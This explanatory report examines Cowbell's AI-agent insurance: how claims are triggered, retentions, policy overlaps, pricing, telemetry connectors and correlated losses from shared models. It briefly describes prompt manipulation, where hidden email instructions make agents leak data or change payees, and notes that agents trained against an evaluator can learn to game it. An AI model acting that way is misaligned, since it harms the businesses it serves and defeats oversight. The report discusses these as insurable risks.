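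When an agent repeats a wrong answer, the payout depends on whether the policy counts the resulting claims as one incident or many. Suppose the agent gives 40 customers the same wrong advice, and each has a valid claim for $2,000. If the policy treats them as one incident with a $10,000 retention, the insurer pays $70,000 of the $80,000. If it treats them as 40 incidents, each is below the retention and the insurer pays nothing. Cowbell's 2021 cyber form defines incidents with a common cause as "interrelated". If the AI policy has a similar definition and applies it to the retention, the plumbing company would pay $10,000 instead of the full $80,000.

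### When an employee approved the error

Suppose the payments agent prepares a batch of 200 invoices with six duplicates, and the bookkeeper clicks "approve". The output was inaccurate, so there was still an AI Incident. But the agent had approval, so the business could not use acting without approval, one of the three causes under direct transaction loss. It would have to argue that the approval step was a control and that it failed.

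The insurer would probably answer that a person made the decision, and Cowbell has promoted the policy for agents that act on their own. So a business that checks its agent's payments might recover less than one whose agent ignored an approval rule, even if both lost the same amount.

### When nobody set the control

The terms "required approval" and "established controls" apply only if the business has set such rules for its agent. A business that lets its agent do anything has to rely on other grounds for coverage, such as inaccurate output or manipulation. Those would still trigger incident response, but they might not be enough to cover a misdirected payment.

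The business is in a worse position if it told the insurer it had a control that it never set. Benchmark Insurance Company relied on the statements in Canton's application when it issued the town's 2021 cyber policy. If the AI policy's insurer does the same, and the plumbing company states that its agent cannot pay more than $5,000 without approval, the insurer may refuse a $60,000 claim or try to cancel the policy when it finds no such limit.

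### Which policy pays first?

If hidden instructions in an email made the agent leak the customer list, the company's cyber policy would probably cover the breach. Cowbell's AI policy might cover it too, as both manipulation and data exposure.

Most policies have an "other insurance" clause for losses that another policy also covers. The clause may make the policy pay first, share the loss with other policies, or pay only after they have run out. If both policies are written to pay last, US courts often disregard the two clauses and make the insurers share the loss, commonly in proportion to their policy limits. This protects the company in the end, but each insurer may first wait for the other to pay. Cowbell hasn't published the clause in its AI policy.

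The overlap is clearest with Cowbell's own cyber policy, Prime One. It covers misuse or manipulation of AI systems that exposes data or compromises a system, according to Cowbell's *Prime One* brochure. But Prime One is for larger companies, and Cowbell's comparison of its cyber products lists no AI incident cover for Prime 250, which smaller companies can buy. A small business is therefore less likely to have two policies that both name AI, though its cyber policy may still cover a leak without mentioning AI.

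Buying both policies through Cowbell might not prevent a dispute, because different insurers may issue them. The comparison lists a Chaucer company as the insurer for Prime One, and either Palomar Excess and Surplus Insurance Company or Chaucer for Prime 250.

Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* argues that AI creates no new category of insured risk. Chubb expects AI losses to reach insurers as familiar claims, such as data breaches, fraud and professional negligence, but with more complicated triggers. This describes the bookkeeping example well, but not the looping agent's usage charges or the duplicate payments. Chubb sells many of the older policies, so it has an interest in their staying relevant.

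If two policies may cover the same loss, the business should notify both insurers immediately. Cowbell's 2021 cyber form requires notice as soon as possible, and no later than 90 days after the customer discovers the incident. A company that spends four months arguing with one insurer before notifying the other could lose its claim against the second.

### What Cowbell has not published

As of early December 2026, Cowbell does not appear to have published the AI policy's wording, a brochure or a product page. The table lists the main missing terms, with examples from the product comparison and Canton's 2021 cyber policy. The examples show what sort of numbers to ask for, but the AI policy's terms may be quite different.

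| Missing from the AI policy | What Cowbell's cyber policies show |
|---|---|
| Limit | Up to $5 million for Prime 250 and $10 million for Prime One |
| Sublimits | $100,000 or $500,000 for a few items in Canton's policy, which had a $1 million limit |
| Retention | At least $1,000 for both Prime products; $25,000 for most items in Canton's policy |
| Price | About $21,400 a year for Canton's policy |
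| Exclusions | 20 in Canton's policy |
| Timing of claims | Claims-made for both Prime products |
| Earlier mistakes | Prime One can cover all prior acts, or only those after a set date |

If the retention in the payables example were $25,000, like Canton's, instead of $10,000, the policy would pay $50,000 and the business would bear $45,000.

Exclusions may matter even more than the numbers. The insurance broker Founder Shield describes a generative AI liability policy that excludes standard cyberattacks, intentional misuse and companies that sell AI products. LLMjacking usually begins with an ordinary cyberattack, so if Cowbell excluded those attacks, it would need an exception to cover LLMjacking.

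A claims-made policy generally pays only for claims made while it is in force. If the bookkeeping firm's agent files wrong returns in March 2027, the firm lets its AI policy lapse in January 2028, and the clients demand their money that summer, a claims-made policy would normally not pay, even though the firm had cover when the mistake happened. Canton's policy offered extra time to report claims, at 75 percent of the annual premium for 12 months and 150 percent for 36.

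The same problem applies to the burned customer's claim. CGL policies usually cover an injury that happens during the policy period, no matter when the injured person sues. But if an insurer adds the CG 40 47 exclusion and the plumbing company buys a claims-made AI policy to fill the gap, the company has to keep renewing the AI policy until the customer can no longer sue.

Cowbell says only that its cover "may include" the items it has named, and some could be optional. Under the 2021 cyber form, a part of the cover applies only if a limit for it appears in the customer's declarations, the pages at the front of the policy that list what the customer bought. The full form could therefore describe LLMjacking cover that a particular business doesn't have.

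Prime One might not cover everything that Cowbell's publicity suggests. In *The Sound Approach to AI Risk Insurance*, chief executive Jack Kudale gives an AI agent accidentally wiping a database as an example of the shocks that Prime One "explicitly absorbs". The brochure describes cover for restoring data after a cyber incident or a system failure, which could include that accident. But the product page limits data restoration to data compromised by a network security incident, which an accidental deletion might not be. The brochure also warns readers not to treat its examples and descriptions as a guarantee of cover.

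## How can an insurer judge and price the risk of an AI agent?

An insurer sets a price by estimating how often its customers will claim and how much the average claim will cost. It normally bases both estimates on past claims. Cowbell has no past claims for its AI policy, so it must rely on claims from other kinds of insurance, on judgment, and on what it can learn about each applicant's agent.

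### How a price is built

Suppose an insurer expects 2 percent of small firms with AI agents to claim each year, at an average cost of $60,000 per claim. (All figures in the pricing examples below are invented.) The expected cost per customer is 2 percent of $60,000, or $1,200 a year. The premium must be higher because it also pays for staff, brokers' commission, reinsurance and profit. If the insurer wants 60 percent of the premium to go to claims, it divides $1,200 by 0.6 and charges $2,000.

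If the true frequency is 4 percent, claims cost an average of $2,400 per customer, or 120 percent of the $2,000 premium. If the insurer's other costs are $800 per policy, it loses an average of $1,200 per policy.

An insurer that prices for a claim frequency of 2 percent when the true frequency is 4 percent might not notice for a while. With 100 customers, it would expect two claims a year when it should expect four. There is nearly one chance in four that it will see two or fewer in the first year and think its price is fine. With 1,000 customers, it would be comparing 20 expected claims with 40, a difference much harder to mistake for luck. Lawsuits add to the delay, since someone hurt in 2027 may not sue until 2028 or later.

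### What the loss data show

IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* explains that insurers learn what a policy should cover from claims made over time. AI became common too recently for insurers to have much claims history, and most of the available figures don't measure insured losses at small businesses.

Lawsuits are the easiest sign of risk to count. CSIS, citing data from the AI insurer Testudo, reports that the cumulative number of generative AI suits rose 978 percent from 2021 to 2025. A cumulative total includes every earlier suit, so it can never fall. Growth in 2024–25 alone was 137 percent.

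An insurer can't tell from a rising number of lawsuits alone whether AI is becoming riskier, because people are also using it more. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI (the most advanced models) grew by over 300 percent in 2025. If suits multiplied by about 2.4 while spending multiplied by at least four, the number of suits per dollar spent fell by around 40 percent. The comparison is rough, because lawsuits lag behind the events that cause them and the two periods may not match exactly. Many of the best-known suits are also against AI developers, over copyright or harm to chatbot users, so they are of little use in judging the risk of an AI agent that handles a plumber's payments.

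Surveys of insurance professionals don't show what share of businesses have had an AI loss. In Gallagher's survey, one in five professionals reported a client's AI loss, and insurance had fully covered just over half of those losses, according to *Gallagher Re* (2026). Suppose 100 brokers each have 200 clients. If 20 of the brokers each know of one client with a loss, then 20 of the 20,000 businesses have had one, or 0.1 percent. If those 20 brokers each know of ten clients with losses, the figure is 1 percent. The survey result would be the same in both cases, but the second would justify a premium ten times as high.

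Security researchers count attacks whether or not they cost anyone money. Li cites a review of the add-on marketplace for the agent OpenClaw that found 341 malicious items and more than 9,000 compromised installations by February 2026. An insurer would want to know how many of those installations belonged to businesses and how much each business lost.

### Reliability and severity

Trout and colleagues conclude that insurability is "trending the wrong way". They accept that agents are becoming more accurate, but argue that reliability is improving more slowly than capability. An agent is reliable, in their sense, if it behaves consistently and predictably and copes with unusual conditions.

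This matters because people give more work to an agent that can do more. Suppose the plumbing company's agent handles 50 tasks a month and makes mistakes in 2 percent of them, which is one mistake a month. A better agent makes mistakes in 0.5 percent of its tasks, but the owner gives it 400 tasks a month, so it makes two mistakes. If the new tasks include paying suppliers as well as booking appointments, each mistake may also cost more.

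The evidence that losses are getting larger is weaker. Trout and colleagues note that the most serious known incidents have gone from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025. But the worst case on record will tend to get worse as the number of cases grows, even if the typical case stays the same. The deaths also arose from people's conversations with chatbots rather than the office tasks Cowbell has in mind. A plumbing company's agent could still cause a serious injury, as with the customer who was told to relight a boiler, but an insurer can't judge how likely that is from the trend in headlines.

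Trout and colleagues' argument about speed is more convincing. The length of task that agents can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months. If that continues, agents could be handling tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy as when the insurer set the price. Claims from 2027 would then involve agents that many customers no longer use in 2028. Trout and colleagues therefore expect claims data to lose its value quickly, which would help a newcomer compete with Cowbell but would also leave every insurer guessing at the risk.

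### Cowbell's three rating factors

Cowbell scores applicants for cyber insurance on eight "Cowbell Factors", ratings of different parts of a business's risk. It has added three more for AI, covering observability, autonomy and governance. Bacudo reports that underwriters use them alongside other information about the applicant.

The observability factor measures whether a business knows which AI systems it is running, what data they can reach and how important their decisions are. It also covers whether a person can review, interrupt or reverse what a system does. Cowbell says the autonomy factor measures how safely and reliably the systems work. It includes how often they produce made-up information, how easily an outsider can manipulate them, whether they leak data, and how much they depend on other companies' software. The governance factor covers records, testing, access controls and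 written policies, including whether the business follows recognized frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

Cowbell does not make clear which factor measures how much an agent is allowed to do. On its general page about the factors, it defines autonomy as the authority a business gives its AI, including whether the AI can act without human approval. In the longer description, it places human oversight under observability and describes autonomy mostly in terms of reliability. An underwriter could therefore count the same missing approval step under both factors. Cowbell has not explained how it combines the three factors or how much they change the premium.

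The governance factor could also penalize small firms. A large score for documents would favor the businesses that are best at producing them. A company of eight people is unlikely to have hired a team to test its agent by attacking it, or to have adopted an international standard, but it may still be a good risk if its agent can only read a calendar.

Cowbell has good reason to look at the business as well as the AI model. Two businesses can use the same model and have very different risks, depending on what each lets the model do. Cowbell compares relying on a model's test scores to reading an engine's blueprint to predict whether a driver will crash.

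### Two applicants

Suppose two plumbing companies, Alder and Birch, apply for the policy. Each has eight employees, uses the same AI model and pays about 40 supplier bills a month. Alder's agent prepares the payments and a bookkeeper sends them, while Birch's agent sends them itself.

| Question for the underwriter | Alder (agent drafts) | Birch (agent sends) |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone stop a wrong payment? | Yes, the bookkeeper sees each one before the money leaves | Only if a payment limit or an alert catches it |
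| What happens if the agent misreads a bill? | The draft is wrong | The money leaves the account |
| What happens if a fraudster manipulates the agent? | The bookkeeper may notice the new bank details | The fraudster may be paid within minutes |
| What records would help? | A list of who approved each payment | A log of the agent's actions and a written payment limit |

Birch is the greater risk, and an underwriter could reasonably charge it two or three times as much as Alder. But the difference depends on how carefully Alder's bookkeeper checks payments. Someone who has approved 400 correct payments in a row may approve the next one without reading it, and then Alder has nearly the same risk as Birch. A low payment limit could also make Birch safer than the table suggests. If its bank limits the agent to $1,000 a day, Birch can't lose $60,000 in a single day.

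### What the connectors read

If an underwriter asked Alder and Birch how their agents work, their answers would not show whether anything changed after the policy began. Cowbell therefore offers connectors, which link its platform to a customer's software. Bacudo reports that businesses can connect Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT to Cowbell's AI factors.

Cowbell says the AI connectors collect "telemetry", or automatic records of activity. These records help underwriters see where and how a business uses AI, which controls it has and what is changing. Cowbell does not appear to have published a list of the data fields, so a customer cannot yet tell whether a connector reads the text of its employees' conversations or only counts them. According to Cowbell's page on its older cyber connectors, those read limited information about security settings, but the new ones may read different data.

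Other products give some idea of what data is technically available. Section, which measures how employees use AI, also connects to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For ChatGPT, Section's *AI Connectors Overview* lists how many days a person was active and how many conversations and messages they had. The connection Section uses can show activity message by message.

Anthropic goes further with Claude Cowork, a product in which Claude does office tasks, by letting businesses export records of that work to a monitoring system. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the records always include users' email addresses and the locations of connected folders. Depending on the settings, they can also include details of each command the agent ran. No public information shows that Cowbell's connectors use either source.

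Records like these could show that Birch's agent sent a payment at 2 a.m., but not whether Birch owed the money. Cowbell draws this distinction in *An Agent You Don’t Measure Is an Agent You Can’t Trust*, which argues that activity records are necessary but do not amount to an evaluation.

The connectors might miss an agent that a small firm buys from a software company, because the software company holds the account with the AI developer. The plumbing company could connect the ChatGPT account its owner uses to draft emails, and the connectors could still miss the agent that pays its suppliers.

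Li considers the lack of records a large part of why agents are hard to price. Even partial records could help when a customer makes a claim. Stored telemetry could help Birch prove that its agent exceeded a limit, or help the insurer prove that Birch never set one.

### Pricing from tests

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use performance test results in place of some of the missing claims data. An insurer might give Birch's agent 1,000 sample bills, some of them duplicates or forgeries. If the agent wrongly pays five, the insurer can estimate that the agent will make about two or three wrong payments among the 480 real bills Birch receives in a year. The insurer must then estimate how large those payments will be and how much Birch will recover.

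Testing an agent gives the insurer a score before anyone has filed a claim, and the insurer can repeat the test whenever the agent changes. But the score is only as good as the sample of test cases. Real bills arrive with missing pages and angry emails, and fraudsters will try tricks the testers didn't think of. An insurer can't know how much to discount a premium for a good score until it has compared test results with its claims.

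Cost is a more immediate problem. A $2,000 premium leaves only $800 after claims to pay two brokers, the insurer's staff and everyone else. A specialist who spent half a day testing Birch's agent could use up most of that, so any testing of small customers' agents would have to be automatic.

In Cowbell's *AI and Insurance*, chief executive Jack Kudale says the company's system draws on seven years of claims data, and he expects "dedicated pricing models" for AI to develop over time. The loss data behind the Cowbell Factors comes from cyber cases, so it should help Cowbell price risks that resemble ordinary cybercrime, such as a stolen login or a deceived payments agent. It is less useful for pricing an agent's own mistakes, such as filing tax returns at last year's rates.

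### When the riskiest customers are the keenest

Adverse selection occurs when the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy insurance and the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. Suppose 100 firms like Alder each have a 1 percent chance of a $60,000 claim in a year, and 100 firms like Birch each have a 3 percent chance. If 60 percent of each premium goes to claims, a fair premium would be $1,000 for Alder and $3,000 for Birch.

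An insurer that can't tell low-risk firms like Alder from high-risk firms like Birch charges them all the average, $2,000. Alder then pays too much for its risk, and Birch pays too little. If half the firms like Alder decline to buy, the insurer has 50 low-risk customers and 100 high-risk ones. It collects $300,000 in premiums and expects $210,000 in claims, or 70 percent of premiums. To return to the planned 60 percent, it would have to charge about $2,333, and more firms like Alder would leave. If they all left, the premium would be $3,000 and the policy would be useful only to firms like Birch.

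The wording of Cowbell's policy could make this worse, because Alder might struggle to claim for a payment that its own bookkeeper approved. With both less risk and less cover, Alder would have less reason to buy the policy.

CSIS treats this kind of hidden information as the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. Insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the controls they describe exist. But adverse selection also requires customers to know their own risk, and many small firms don't. The owner of Birch knows that the agent can send money but may not know how often such agents get tricked. Cowbell, with records from many businesses, could eventually know more about that than Birch does. Cautious owners may also be more likely to buy insurance of any kind, which would counteract adverse selection.

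The insurer could remove much of the problem in the example by asking on the application whether the agent can send payments without approval. If applicants answer honestly, the insurer can charge Alder $1,000 and Birch $3,000.

Cowbell credits its OMNI system with 53 percent growth in new business since adopting it. That growth may reflect quicker quotes, but it does not show that Cowbell can price the risk of AI agents accurately. An insurer that charges risky customers too little also grows quickly, and learns that its prices were too low when the claims arrive.

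### When insurance makes people careless

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once a loss is insured. Suppose Birch pays someone $1,500 a year to check the agent's payments each week, which lowers the chance of a $60,000 loss from 5 percent to 2 percent. Without insurance, the checks save Birch an average of $1,800 a year, so they are worth paying for. If a policy covers the whole loss, the checks save Birch nothing, so Birch has a reason to stop them.

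The usual remedy is a retention, the part of a loss that the insured firm pays itself. With a $10,000 retention, the checks save Birch 3 percent of $10,000, or $300, which is still far less than the $1,500 they cost. The retention would have to reach $50,000 before the checks saved Birch as much as they cost, and few small firms would want a policy that left them to pay most of a $60,000 loss.

If the insurer can monitor Birch and see that it makes the checks, it can expect to pay $1,500 less in claims, because it pays $50,000 of each loss and the checks lower the chance of a loss by three percentage points. With 60 percent of premium going to claims, the insurer could cut Birch's premium by $2,500. That discount would give Birch a good reason to keep checking, which the retention can't do.

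But the discount has to depend on what the checks find. In the January 2023 version of its *Cowbell Connectors Overview* (2021), Cowbell offered some cyber customers a 5 percent premium credit for switching on one connector, "regardless of findings". This was a sensible way to get customers to share data, but it did not reward them for what the data showed, and 5 percent of a $2,000 premium is only $100. Cowbell has not said whether buyers of the AI policy will get a credit.

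Real businesses won't become as careless as the arithmetic implies. Birch's owner would still have to spend days sorting out a wrong payment, explain it to suppliers and face a higher premium the next year. Moral hazard is more likely to appear as small delays, such as putting off turning on a software setting that would cap the agent's payments.

### What retentions and sublimits do to the price

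Retentions and sublimits also lower the price directly. The first example had a 2 percent chance of an average $60,000 loss, and the table shows one set of losses that would produce those figures. For simplicity, every loss of a given kind is the same size. The last column applies a $10,000 retention and then a $50,000 sublimit on misdirected payments.

| Loss | Chance per year | Size of loss | Expected cost, full cover | Expected cost, with retention and sublimit |
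|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway usage bill | 1.5% | $10,000 | $150 | $0 |
| Misdirected payment | 0.4% | $100,000 | $400 | $200 |
| Injury claim | 0.1% | $650,000 | $650 | $640 |
| **Total** | **2.0%** | **$60,000 on average** | **$1,200** | **$840** |
| **Premium at a 60% share** | | | **$2,000** | **$1,400** |

The retention removes three-quarters of the claims and the insurer's cost of handling them. The sublimit halves the cost of misdirected payments. Together they cut the premium by $600, but the customer gets no help with its most likely loss.

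The injury claim accounts for about three-quarters of the remaining expected cost, and its likelihood is the figure the insurer knows least about. With 1,000 customers, the insurer expects one such claim a year on average, and there is more than a one-in-three chance that it sees none. If the true chance per customer were 0.2 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, the insurer might need several years to find out. It could exclude injuries or limit what it pays for them, but injury cover is one of the things a small firm most needs if its general liability policy has an AI exclusion.

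### Is the risk insurable at all?

Insurers commonly judge whether a risk can be insured using nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in the 1980s. Four concern the losses themselves: whether they happen at random, whether they happen often enough to estimate, and whether the insurer could bear the largest possible loss and the average loss. The other five are hidden information, whether customers can afford the premium, whether the coverage limits are acceptable to them, and whether public policy and the law allow the insurance.

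The Geneva Association applied the criteria to generative AI in 2025. According to CSIS's list of main findings, generative AI fails on the size of the largest loss, on how often losses happen, and on hidden information, which insurers call information asymmetry. CSIS considers the remaining six criteria to be in doubt. CSIS's summary also counts three failures but lists only five criteria as under strain, which would leave one satisfied. The difference of one criterion doesn't change much for a buyer of Cowbell's policy.

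Those three failures affect the policy differently. A policy limit caps the insurer's loss from any one customer. If Birch has a $1 million limit, it can't cost the insurer $10 million, but many customers could claim at once if their agents share a fault. Loss frequency should become clearer as claims arrive, unless agents change so quickly that old claims stop being useful. Cowbell's factors and connectors are meant to reduce information asymmetry.

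CSIS argues that every other failure becomes easier to repair once insurers can see what their customers are doing. Insurers do need to know who uses which agents to count losses properly and judge how often they happen. This information helps less with the maximum loss. An insurer that knows 5,000 customers rely on the same model can estimate how bad a failure could be, but that doesn't make the failure smaller.

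Insurers can also cover a risk that fails some of these criteria. They can set low limits, exclude the worst events and charge extra for what they don't know. The criteria are therefore more useful for predicting how generous a policy will be than for predicting whether anyone will sell one.

### Does underwriting make customers safer?

Insurers have made some technologies safer. CSIS cites US fire codes, which come largely from an association that fire insurers founded in 1896, and crash-test ratings from an institute that car insurers fund. Trout and colleagues add Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. They also cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled records of medical malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices. Deaths fell sharply, and insurance became easier to get.

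This could plausibly work with AI agents. An insurance application may be the first time anyone asks the owner of a plumbing company whether the company's agent has a payment limit. If setting one saves $500 on the premium, many owners will do it promptly.

Cowbell's position differs from the historical examples in two ways. Those examples relied on organizations that many insurers shared, whereas a single insurer that pays for safety research also helps its competitors. A vendor can also update an AI model overnight, whereas an electrical fitting stays the same after a laboratory tests it. Cowbell advises businesses to treat every change to an agent's model, instructions or permissions as a new version and measure it again. This is good advice, but it is a lot of work for a firm with no technical staff.

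Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison. Daniel Schwarcz, who studies insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, found that it largely failed to improve customers' security. CSIS says that cyber insurers' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice, but also that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' controls. Both statements can be true, because a business may have bought the security products its insurer asked about or only claimed to have them, and the insurer often couldn't tell which.

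Insurers may be making the same mistake with AI. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's believed their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses said they had mature governance for autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, and a small firm can manage a simple agent adequately without a mature governance system. But an insurer that assumes its customers are careful has little reason to check how they manage their agents.

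The best reply is that AI insurers can build in verification from the start. CSIS wants governments to license independent organizations to check businesses against standards an auditor can test. Trout and colleagues recommend accredited auditors and regular tests of the agents themselves. Cowbell's connectors are a cheaper form of verification, since they could show that a customer's agent has begun sending payments that it used to only draft. The insurer could then warn the customer or raise the premium at renewal.

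Cowbell has also argued that an agent's permissions should depend on its measured performance, with more approval steps when the results get worse. An insurer could write that rule into a policy, which might make customers safer but could also leave a firm without coverage because its staff missed a warning. Cowbell has not said what happens to a customer's coverage if a connector detects a problem.

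Cowbell warns that an agent trained against a known evaluator can learn to satisfy the evaluator instead of doing the job. Businesses may similarly try to raise their score by writing an AI policy that nobody follows, because having one earns credit under the governance factor.

Claims will eventually provide better evidence, but they will be easy to misread. If customers who switch on a connector file claims less often than those who don't, the connector may have helped them, or careful businesses may have been more willing to switch it on. Cowbell could tell which explanation is right by randomly choosing which connected customers receive warnings, then comparing later claims between those who receive them and those who don't.

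## Could one fault cause losses at many insured businesses at once?

One fault could cause losses at many insured businesses at once if many of them use the same AI model or agent. For example, a plumbing company in Ohio and a bookkeeping firm in Texas could both lose money on the same morning if their agents run on a model that has just started misreading decimal points. Insurers call such losses correlated because they share a cause. They are harder to insure than the same number of unrelated losses, even if the average cost is the same.

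### Why more customers may not help

An insurer can't know which customers will claim, but it can predict total claims fairly well if customers' losses are independent, meaning that one customer's loss doesn't change the chance of another's. The percentage error in such a forecast tends to shrink as the number of customers grows.

The variance of the number of claims measures how far that number tends to stray from its average. If each policy has at most one claim a year:

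**Variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]**

Here n is the number of policies, p is the chance that any one policy has a claim, and r is the correlation between any two policies' claims. r is 0 if claims are independent and 1 if either all customers claim or none do. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is measured in claims.

If an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 2 percent chance of a claim in a given year, it expects 200 claims a year. If claims are independent, the standard deviation is about 14, and the insurer will have between 172 and 228 claims in roughly 19 years out of 20. If the correlation between any two policies' claims is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 141.

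A correlation of 0.01 means that when one customer claims, the chance that any other particular customer also claims is about 3 percent instead of 2. This effect is small for each pair of customers, but it adds up because 10,000 customers form almost 50 million pairs.

Selling more policies doesn't make correlated claims much more predictable. With 100,000 policies and independent claims, the standard deviation would fall from 7 percent of the expected number of claims to about 2 percent. With a correlation of 0.01 between claims, it would stay at about 70 percent.

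### What one bad event could cost

Suppose one fault hits 3,000 of the 10,000 policyholders and costs each of them $60,000 (these figures are invented). The claims come to $180 million, but at $2,000 a policy, the insurer collects only $20 million a year in premiums. It would need nine years of premiums to pay for that one event, with nothing left for other claims or its staff.

Such an event could be very rare and still matter. If a fault hits 3,000 customers at random, about a 1-in-440 chance of it happening each year is enough to produce a correlation of 0.01. The insurer could easily add the average cost, about $41 per policy per year, to the price, but it would be harder to have $180 million available in the year the fault happens.

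Leung and colleagues judge that this kind of risk fails the test of economic feasibility, because no customer would pay a premium that covered the largest correlated loss. In the example, covering that loss would add $18,000 to each premium. But insurers don't normally collect the full cost of a catastrophe in a single year. They hold capital or buy reinsurance, so the price depends on the cost of doing so and on how likely the event is. Nobody knows how likely such an event is for AI agents. If the chance were one in 20 instead of one in 440, the average cost would be $900 per policy.

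It is plausible that 3,000 customers share one model provider. Trout and colleagues report that over 80 percent of AI deployments depend on three providers, so at least one of the three must account for about 27 percent or more of deployments. Fewer customers would use the same version of the same model, and fewer still would suffer the same loss from it.

### Updates, attacks and outages

Suppose a provider releases a new version of its model that misreads the amounts on some invoices. Each overpayment would be an AI Incident, but a simple misreading may fall outside Cowbell's cover for direct transaction loss. That gap would hurt customers but protect the insurer from much of the cost of a faulty update.

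The policy seems more exposed to an attack that works on every agent of one type. A fraudster might discover wording that makes an agent change a supplier's bank details, then email it to thousands of small firms. Cowbell names manipulation both as a trigger and as a cause of covered transaction losses, so each successful theft would probably lead to a valid claim. Small firms can't count on being overlooked. CSIS argues that if AI cuts the cost of an attack to nearly zero, criminals will find it worthwhile to target businesses they used to ignore.

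None of the nine branches of Cowbell's trigger describes an agent that is merely unavailable during an outage, so the plumbing company probably couldn't claim under the AI policy for a day of missed bookings. A cyber policy that covers failures at a supplier might pay instead. An outage could still cause an AI Incident indirectly. If the agent stopped halfway through paying 40 bills and paid the first 20 again when it restarted, the company could claim for the duplicate payments.

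A provider may also withdraw a model. In June 2026, after the US government intervened, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, which had been available for three days. It restored the model on 1 July. A business that depends on a withdrawn model faces a long outage, and the owner may also rush to move the agent to a different model without testing it.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but many of the computers had to be fixed by hand.

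Early industry estimates put the insured loss between about $300 million and $1.5 billion. Even the highest estimate was only about a tenth of the roughly $15 billion in premiums that cyber insurers were then collecting worldwide each year. Much of the damage was uninsured. Cyber policies often start paying for lost income only after a waiting period, commonly eight to 12 hours, and large companies tend to have high retentions.

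CSIS treats the outage as a precedent for a defect in a shared AI model. The outage is a good guide to how fast a bad update can spread, but a less reliable guide to the cost. A waiting period doesn't reduce the loss from a payment that has already gone to the wrong account. A business also might not notice for weeks that its agent has been overpaying suppliers, whereas it would notice a crashed computer right away.

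CSIS also argues that each organization's own systems limit ordinary cyber losses, whereas losses from a shared model have no such limit. That overstates the difference, because CrowdStrike's customers had separate systems that still crashed at the same time. Insurers have therefore faced this problem before, though with software whose failures were easier to see.

A more recent outage, at a major technology provider in November 2025, caused an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion in losses, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. The estimate is for the total cost of the outage, not the amount insurers paid.

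### Would the same fault cause the same loss?

A fault in a shared model won't necessarily cause a loss at every business that uses it, because businesses give the model different instructions, permissions and controls. Of the 3,000 businesses in the example, perhaps 900 let their agents send payments, and a payment limit or an alert stops the mistake at 600 of those. The remaining 300 lose $60,000 each, or $18 million in total. That is a tenth of the original figure, but still more than the $12 million the insurer would have set aside for the year's claims if it budgeted 60 percent of its premiums for them.

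A $1 million policy limit doesn't reduce the total payout when each loss is $60,000. A $10,000 sublimit on misdirected payments would reduce it from the original $180 million to $30 million, but each customer who lost $60,000 would then bear $50,000 of the loss.

Small businesses may also use AI in more similar ways than large ones do. A bank may write its own instructions for an AI model and test them for months, while a plumbing company is more likely to buy a finished agent from a software company and keep the default settings. If 3,000 plumbers buy the same agent, their copies probably have the same instructions and permissions. For Cowbell, a popular agent sold to one trade could therefore be a more serious concentration of risk than the underlying model, which thousands of other firms use in different ways.

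### Attempts to model the risk

Insurers estimate hurricane losses by running thousands of simulated storms over a map of the buildings they insure. They don't yet have a comparable method for AI losses. Part of the difficulty, according to Leung and colleagues, is that a model's decline on one kind of question has no obvious start or accepted scale of severity, whereas a hurricane has a name, a date and a wind speed.

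Work published in 2026 mostly describes the problem. In *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Bolivar reports the reinsurance broker's warning that flaws in widely used AI models could cause simultaneous losses across industries and countries. CyberCube, which sells models of cyber losses to insurers, used its briefing for the first half of the year to urge catastrophe modelers to start including AI and to treat shared computing, cloud and AI model providers as possible points of failure.

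CyberCube released its own framework in September. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, sorts AI losses into six families. One family covers failures in technology that many businesses share, including a compromised model, a flawed connector, an outage and a withdrawn model. The framework lists events for insurers to consider but doesn't estimate how often each would happen or what it would cost.

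Laux and colleagues also point out that an insurer can scan a company from outside and learn that it uses Claude, but can't easily learn what it uses Claude for. A business that uses the model to write birthday messages would look the same in such a scan as one that uses it to pay suppliers. Laux and colleagues therefore expect that insurers will need to observe each business regularly from inside, with its consent. Cowbell's connectors could do some of this, and might also help Cowbell work out which customers to warn in an emergency.

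### How an insurer can protect itself

The simplest defense is to limit what the insurer pays for one event. An ordinary aggregate limit caps the total that one customer can collect in a year, which doesn't help when 3,000 customers each make one claim. To limit those losses, the insurer needs a cap on all claims from the same event, or a lower sublimit that applies when an event is widespread. It could also exclude widespread events. Leung and colleagues expect sublimits for these accumulated losses, and exclusions for failures at a model provider, to appear well before any government program.

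These terms move risk back to the customer. Suppose a policy normally covers misdirected payments up to $50,000, but only up to $5,000 if the same fault hits more than 500 businesses (the figures are invented). The plumbing company could do nothing wrong and lose $45,000 of cover because the fault also hit other businesses. It might not know for months which sublimit applied, since someone would have to count the other affected businesses and decide whether they had suffered the same fault. A buyer should ask whether the policy pays less when many businesses have the same problem.

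An insurer can also spread its business across model providers, for example by limiting each provider's customers to a fifth of its policies. That would be difficult while three providers dominate the market, and it would mean turning away good customers because of their software. Different models may also share weaknesses. Insurance Business reports a warning that developers who compete on the same narrow tests may make their models more alike.

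Leung and colleagues suggest that businesses keep a second model provider as a working backup. This helps in an outage, but it doesn't undo a payment that the first model has already sent, and a small firm that buys a finished agent usually can't choose the model.

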